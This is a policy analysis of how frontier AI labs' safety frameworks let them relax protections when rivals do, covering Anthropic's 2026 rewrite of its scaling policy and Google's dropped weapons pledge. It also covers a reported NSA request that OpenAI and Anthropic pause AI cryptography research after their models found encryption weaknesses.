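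Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, this capability counts as Critical, so Lab A needs adequate safeguards even to continue development. It has to wait until 15 March. After that it may lower its requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what Lab B did, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces it publicly. Its protections must also stay stronger than Lab B's, and it must share information to support that claim.

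Lab A could therefore release the model in April with a half-finished filter. It would still need some filter, but almost any would be stronger than Lab B's safeguards, since Lab B has no filter. The condition on overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds, because Lab B has already added most of the risk.

Lab B's release matters less under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that can help design new pathogens, Anthropic plans to use filters at least as strong as its existing ones and apply them to more kinds of request. It includes the stronger filter and security that Lab A is building only in its recommendations for the industry. Lab A could therefore release the model on 2 March with its existing type of filter,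 provided it published its reasons for thinking the benefits justified the risk.

If Lab A's case relied heavily on marginal risk, the lab would also have to compare its protections with its rivals' and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. The decision would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

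Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and has not contained the risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

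Google DeepMind gave itself the most freedom to relax its protections. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Under that wording, Lab A could relax its protections on 16 March without proving what Lab B had done, announcing the change or staying safer than Lab B. Google has revised the framework twice since. A review by the newsletter frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tougher security standard in the April 2026 version but found that Google still relied on internal judgement and had limited outside accountability.

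METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of twelve developers, and these are only three of them. Meta's February 2025 framework allows a similar result through its wording. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but Lab A's model would arguably no longer be unique once Lab B's was on sale. In August 2025 xAI set a limit under which a model should answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden requests in tests. That limit does not depend on what rivals release, although xAI can change it.

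State law does little to stop a lab from using these clauses. California makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. To enforce a promise about rivals, a state attorney general would first have to show that the law covers it.

### What became of Anthropic's pause

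In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Even then, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

By October 2024 the exception, which was in a footnote, covered ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

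On 24 February 2026 Anthropic reversed the default in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It may now continue if it explains why, whereas it previously had to stop unless a rival's conduct gave it an excuse not to. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but conceded that people could easily have thought it was binding itself "to the mast". That was a reasonable conclusion for readers who relied on the policy's first page rather than its footnotes.

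One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it.

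Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Its last reason was that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

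An executive stated the commercial reason more directly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The technical reason explains only part of the change. If fixed thresholds are hard to apply, a lab can sensibly replace them with a general duty to show that a model is safe, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic could still have kept its promise to stop when it failed to show that a model was safe. Making that promise depend on competitors makes sense only as a response to competition. Anthropic was preparing for a choice it expected to face, since it wrote that no one had yet forced it to choose between pausing alone and keeping up with less careful rivals.

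Anthropic has adjusted the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 19 October it published a roadmap promising a policy on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the promised policy as a possible addition to rules on releasing dangerous models.

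### OpenAI's clause in practice

OpenAI added its competitor clause on 15 April 2025. The company explained that a rival's unprotected release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival, to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety". The promise would slow such a race, but OpenAI's minimum would still fall if the least careful lab lowered its standards again.

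OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. When one of its models approached the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026, it added protections and slowed development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability and to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and later said this had hurt its competitive position.

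Altman and Brockman mentioned that drawback in their November memo. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they said OpenAI has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. This is a problem for the clause because OpenAI may use it only after rigorously confirming that a rival's safeguards are weaker. A missing filter on a public model is easy to confirm because anyone can try the model, but weak security around its weights or poor monitoring inside the company is much harder to see.

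OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August, and the clause may not be kept. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said that labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

### Google's weapons pledge

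On 4 February 2025, Google changed its safety framework to make its protections depend on what others did. The same day, it removed from its AI Principles a list of uses it would not pursue.

In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its 2025 principles omit both promises. They commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which would allow many weapons.

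Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a complicated geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. They also said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

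The pledge restricted both customers and Google's own products, so it had a different purpose from a competitor clause. It committed Google to refusing a kind of work even if every other company accepted it. Five months after dropping the pledge, Google was one of the four labs that signed contracts with the Pentagon.

### Government, money and experience

Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy does not appear to have been a response to Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei over military use, although both came on the same day. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two usage limits, which are not in the scaling policy, and Anthropic refused two days later. A comprehensive rewrite is also unlikely to have been prepared in a day, and there is no public evidence that any official asked for it.

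Washington's influence was probably less direct. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would lead governments to impose binding rules on every lab, but federal officials did not do so. A federal rule requiring the same protections of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have removed most of the reason for a competitor clause, at least among American labs. The government is therefore partly responsible for the change, but this does not show that it applied any pressure.

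Rivalry with China explains OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's current policy less well than the labs' general statements suggest. Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and officials fear a one-sided slowdown would give China the lead. But neither the clause nor the policy singles out China. Both apply equally to American competitors, which were the ones taking customers and researchers from each other when the labs wrote them.

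Google is the strongest example of geopolitical influence, since its executives gave geopolitics as a reason for its policy change. But Google also had a financial motive, and it had been returning to defence work for years. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google announced the policy change two weeks after Trump took office, but no published evidence shows that his administration requested it. Google may have both believed that democracies should lead in AI and wanted the contracts.

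Technical experience best explains why labs have changed how they measure danger. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the third version of Google's framework covers more kinds of risk and refines how Google assesses them. Neither change requires a lab to promise less when a rival does.

### The argument over stopping alone

Anthropic's defence is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful lab stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Amodei adds that a leading lab can pull others towards better practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

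Critics answer that a safety commitment is worth having only when it is hard to keep. A lab does not need a written commitment to behave well while everyone else does, and a competitor clause cancels the commitment when a rival behaves badly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now gave no weight to any lab's safety commitments. He later objected to Amodei's account of leadership too, arguing that a lab that races to the front to set an example also pushes its rivals to race, and that by Amodei's own admission it could set an example from second place.

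A conditional promise can discourage a careless release better than an unconditional one, so critics are too quick to treat every such promise as empty. Lab B gains about eleven weeks of sales by shipping early if Lab A will wait whatever happens, but much less if Lab A will wait only as long as Lab B does. For this to work, Lab A must really wait while others are careful, and each lab must be able to see what the others are doing. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has the right form, but it requires strong evidence about all of them. OpenAI has said it lacks that kind of knowledge, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know whether its own conditions apply, so its commitment may never take effect.

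In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without an agreement that others would do the same. OpenAI's pause lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is six weeks, and it began while the company was entering the stock market, where investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Eadicicco. Neither lab fell out of the leading group, which suggests that a lab can take a short pause alone and stay competitive. That weakens the labs' case for needing a way out of a three-month wait. The pauses also count against the prediction that labs free to continue always will. But both companies chose when to stop and for how long, and nobody outside them could have made them wait longer.

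Both labs now say the solution is a standard that applies to every lab. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI proposes common capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own figures to encourage a common measure, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

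## The request to pause AI research on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in the autumn of 2026. In early December, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, had asked both companies to stop research on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed the request, but the companies have confirmed that their unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on every day.

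### The published results on lattices

For several days many people confused two sets of findings, only one of which is public. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly, could break RSA and the other older encryption methods that protect most internet traffic. Cryptographers also build encryption on certain lattice problems because they expect that even a quantum computer could not solve them.

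Nobody has built such a machine, but in August 2024 NIST adopted replacements known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes them efficient.

One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum method that beats earlier ones on some structured-lattice problems, but only on problems far larger than any that real systems use. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, at the sizes in NIST's standards the method would take much more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the machine required would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

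According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the papers and found that the attack "falls far short" of breaking the NIST standards. It advised everyone to keep switching to those standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older methods. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one failure would not expose the data. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Both were judging Anthropic's published work, not the findings that the labs kept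 back.

### The findings the labs kept back

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, the two labs said in a joint statement that OpenAI published that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The labs said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

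Nobody has said publicly which systems are weak, how weak they are, or what an attacker would need. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery and called it "new" and "valid". The public has only statements from two labs and two governments, and no published assessment by independent experts like the one for the lattice papers.

A government has more reason to worry about such a weakness than about an ordinary software bug. A company can fix a bug with an update, but when the mathematics fails, every browser, server and bank terminal that uses the method must switch to a new method. Switching does not protect messages that someone has already copied. If a foreign intelligence service recorded an embassy's encrypted traffic in 2026 and learned how to break the encryption in 2028, it could read those messages even if the embassy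 had changed its encryption in 2027. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

Officials saw no immediate danger but wanted a faster switch, because every month on the old methods adds to the data an adversary can store. A White House memo from June had given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. On 2 December the NSA called for national security systems to speed up the switch immediately, and NIST has promised to retire the old standards earlier, without giving dates. Nine large technology companies endorsed the advice.

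### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Citing the Financial Times, the same article attributes the request to a discovery other than the lattice result. It also reports that the request came before the public rumours began.

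AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions. In their joint statement, the labs do not mention a request but confirm "close consultation on what to disclose and when". That consultation concerns publishing, while the reported request was about doing the research at all. No text of a request has come out, so it is unclear whether the agency meant all work on cryptography or only the search for attacks on systems in use, and how long it wanted the limit to last.

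If the reports are right, the government asked labs to pause cryptography research, which would limit what they may try to find out. The earlier disputes were about the use of models. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued about what a customer may do with a model, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6. No statute gives the NSA a general power to stop private mathematical research, and officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the labs could decline the request.

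As with GPT-5.6, the government issued no order that the labs could appeal. Declining would have meant refusing officials with other influence over the labs, since the NSA helps write the classified hacking benchmarks used in pre-release testing. If a lab agreed and its small team worked under a government contract, officials might be able to classify the team's results and decide whether anyone could publish them.

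Outsiders such as banks and university cryptographers are in a worse position, since they cannot object to a request that nobody has announced. Members of Congress could at least ask about it in private. Hours before the lattice papers came out, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, had asked for a classified briefing from both labs and several agencies on AI's potential to break encryption.

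### What the labs agreed to

In the joint statement the companies described four measures:

- They have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.
- They have tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
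- They are bringing forward the switch to post-quantum encryption in their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

They did not announce a pause. They defended testing models for cryptographic ability as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. AFP took this as a sign that the tests are continuing.

The labs may still have accepted part of what the agency reportedly wanted. If few employees can see the findings and the internal models refuse to help with new attacks, only a small group will be able to continue this research. But the companies did not say how large that group is or whether the NSA has any influence over its work. The public record does not show whether the labs refused the request, partly complied, or had already paused and resumed.

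All of these measures are voluntary, and the added safeguards may hinder people outside the labs. A university researcher checking whether a proposed encryption method is sound does much the same mathematics as someone trying to break a method in use, so a filter may block both. Chris Peikert, a University of Michigan cryptographer who sits on the review panel, had instead asked on 20 November for academics to have the labs' strongest models and enough computing time to test them, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

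### Earlier attempts to restrict cryptography

American officials have tried to slow public work on cryptography before. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a society of engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could break arms export law. The agency said Meyer had written on his own initiative. Martin Hellman of Stanford went ahead despite the warning, presenting his students' papers himself so that they would not risk prosecution. The papers were on public-key cryptography, which later became the basis of secure communication on the internet. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after protests.

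The closest precedent dates from 1981. After NSA director Bobby Inman pressed universities for some control over publication, a panel of mostly academic experts proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a panel member, dissented. Under the proposal, the NSA could ask for changes, but researchers could finish their work and publish it over the agency's objection. It was therefore milder than the pause the NSA reportedly requested in 2026.

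In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. It also investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written a popular encryption program, for three years without charging him. By then, bookshops were already selling books that explained the techniques. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, recalls hearing that NSA cryptographers kept his textbook by their desks but were not allowed to cite it. By 2000, after court challenges and complaints from software companies, the government had dropped most of the export limits.

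Those restrictions failed largely because many people in many countries already understood the mathematics. As far as outsiders know, only two companies and a few governments have the 2026 findings, so secrecy has a better chance of working for a while. Officials also now want everyone to adopt strong encryption quickly, whereas in the 1990s they wanted to keep it away from other people.

Cryptographers still have a reason to distrust research that the NSA supervises. The agency collects foreign communications, and an unpublished weakness could help it do so. In 2013 the New York Times reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which NIST later withdrew. There is no evidence that the agency wants to exploit the new findings, and the faster switch it has called for would make that harder. But outsiders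 would find this hard to check under a private arrangement.

### Secrecy or slower research

The case for keeping the work within a small group is that secrets spread quickly, even among careful people. On 15 November an Anthropic employee posted the main lattice paper, 283 pages long, to a private channel for about 20 experts meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. People soon speculated that Anthropic had broken RSA, and company boards demanded to know whether they were safe, according to CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic*. The paper could not have hurt anyone, but a usable attack might have spread the same way.

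The episode also shows a drawback of partial secrecy, since the experts who knew the truth felt unable to state it. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure the public. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames the breathless commentary more than the delay and thinks people should have waited for the disclosure.

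Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts delaying publication but opposes delaying research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) writes that people should trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she benefits from demand for them, but her argument does not depend on that.

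An example from July supports her first point. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a better attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it. If Anthropic had paused such work in the spring, the weakness might not have been found until after governments and banks had adopted the method.

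The two labs' separate discoveries support her second point. They may have found different weaknesses, but if two companies succeeded within months of each other, a third with a comparable model could too. The labs made the same argument when they noted that American labs "are not the only research labs". They cited foreign competitors as a reason to continue the research, while the NSA's concern about foreign adversaries led it to urge a faster switch to new encryption.

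Delaying a discovery has some value even if rivals will eventually make it. A Chinese lab seven months behind might find the same weakness in the summer of 2027, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have moved their own systems to replacement cryptography. But the two labs have already made the discoveries that alarmed the agency, so a pause could only prevent further ones. It would also stop research that tests whether the replacements are secure, while officials are telling everyone to adopt them.

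A narrower limit would serve both purposes better. The labs could let only a few people search for working attacks on systems in use, and let many more test the replacements. They could also publish the attacks that failed, as the review panel urged, so that nobody abandons a sound method because of a rumour. This separation would be imperfect, because a technique that breaks a proposed method sometimes works on an older one.

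Outsiders could also check a secret finding through a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they know a method without revealing it. Goldwasser helped invent the technique in the 1980s. The blogger extrasmall0 describes Google using one for a result on quantum attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic offered no such proof with their joint statement.

A broad pause would also conflict with the testing that the government wants from the labs. A lab that stopped checking whether its models can break encryption could unknowingly sell one that can, leaving customers to discover the ability. A limit that lasted until federal agencies had replaced their last vulnerable systems could run until 2035, and other labs would probably find the same weaknesses sooner.
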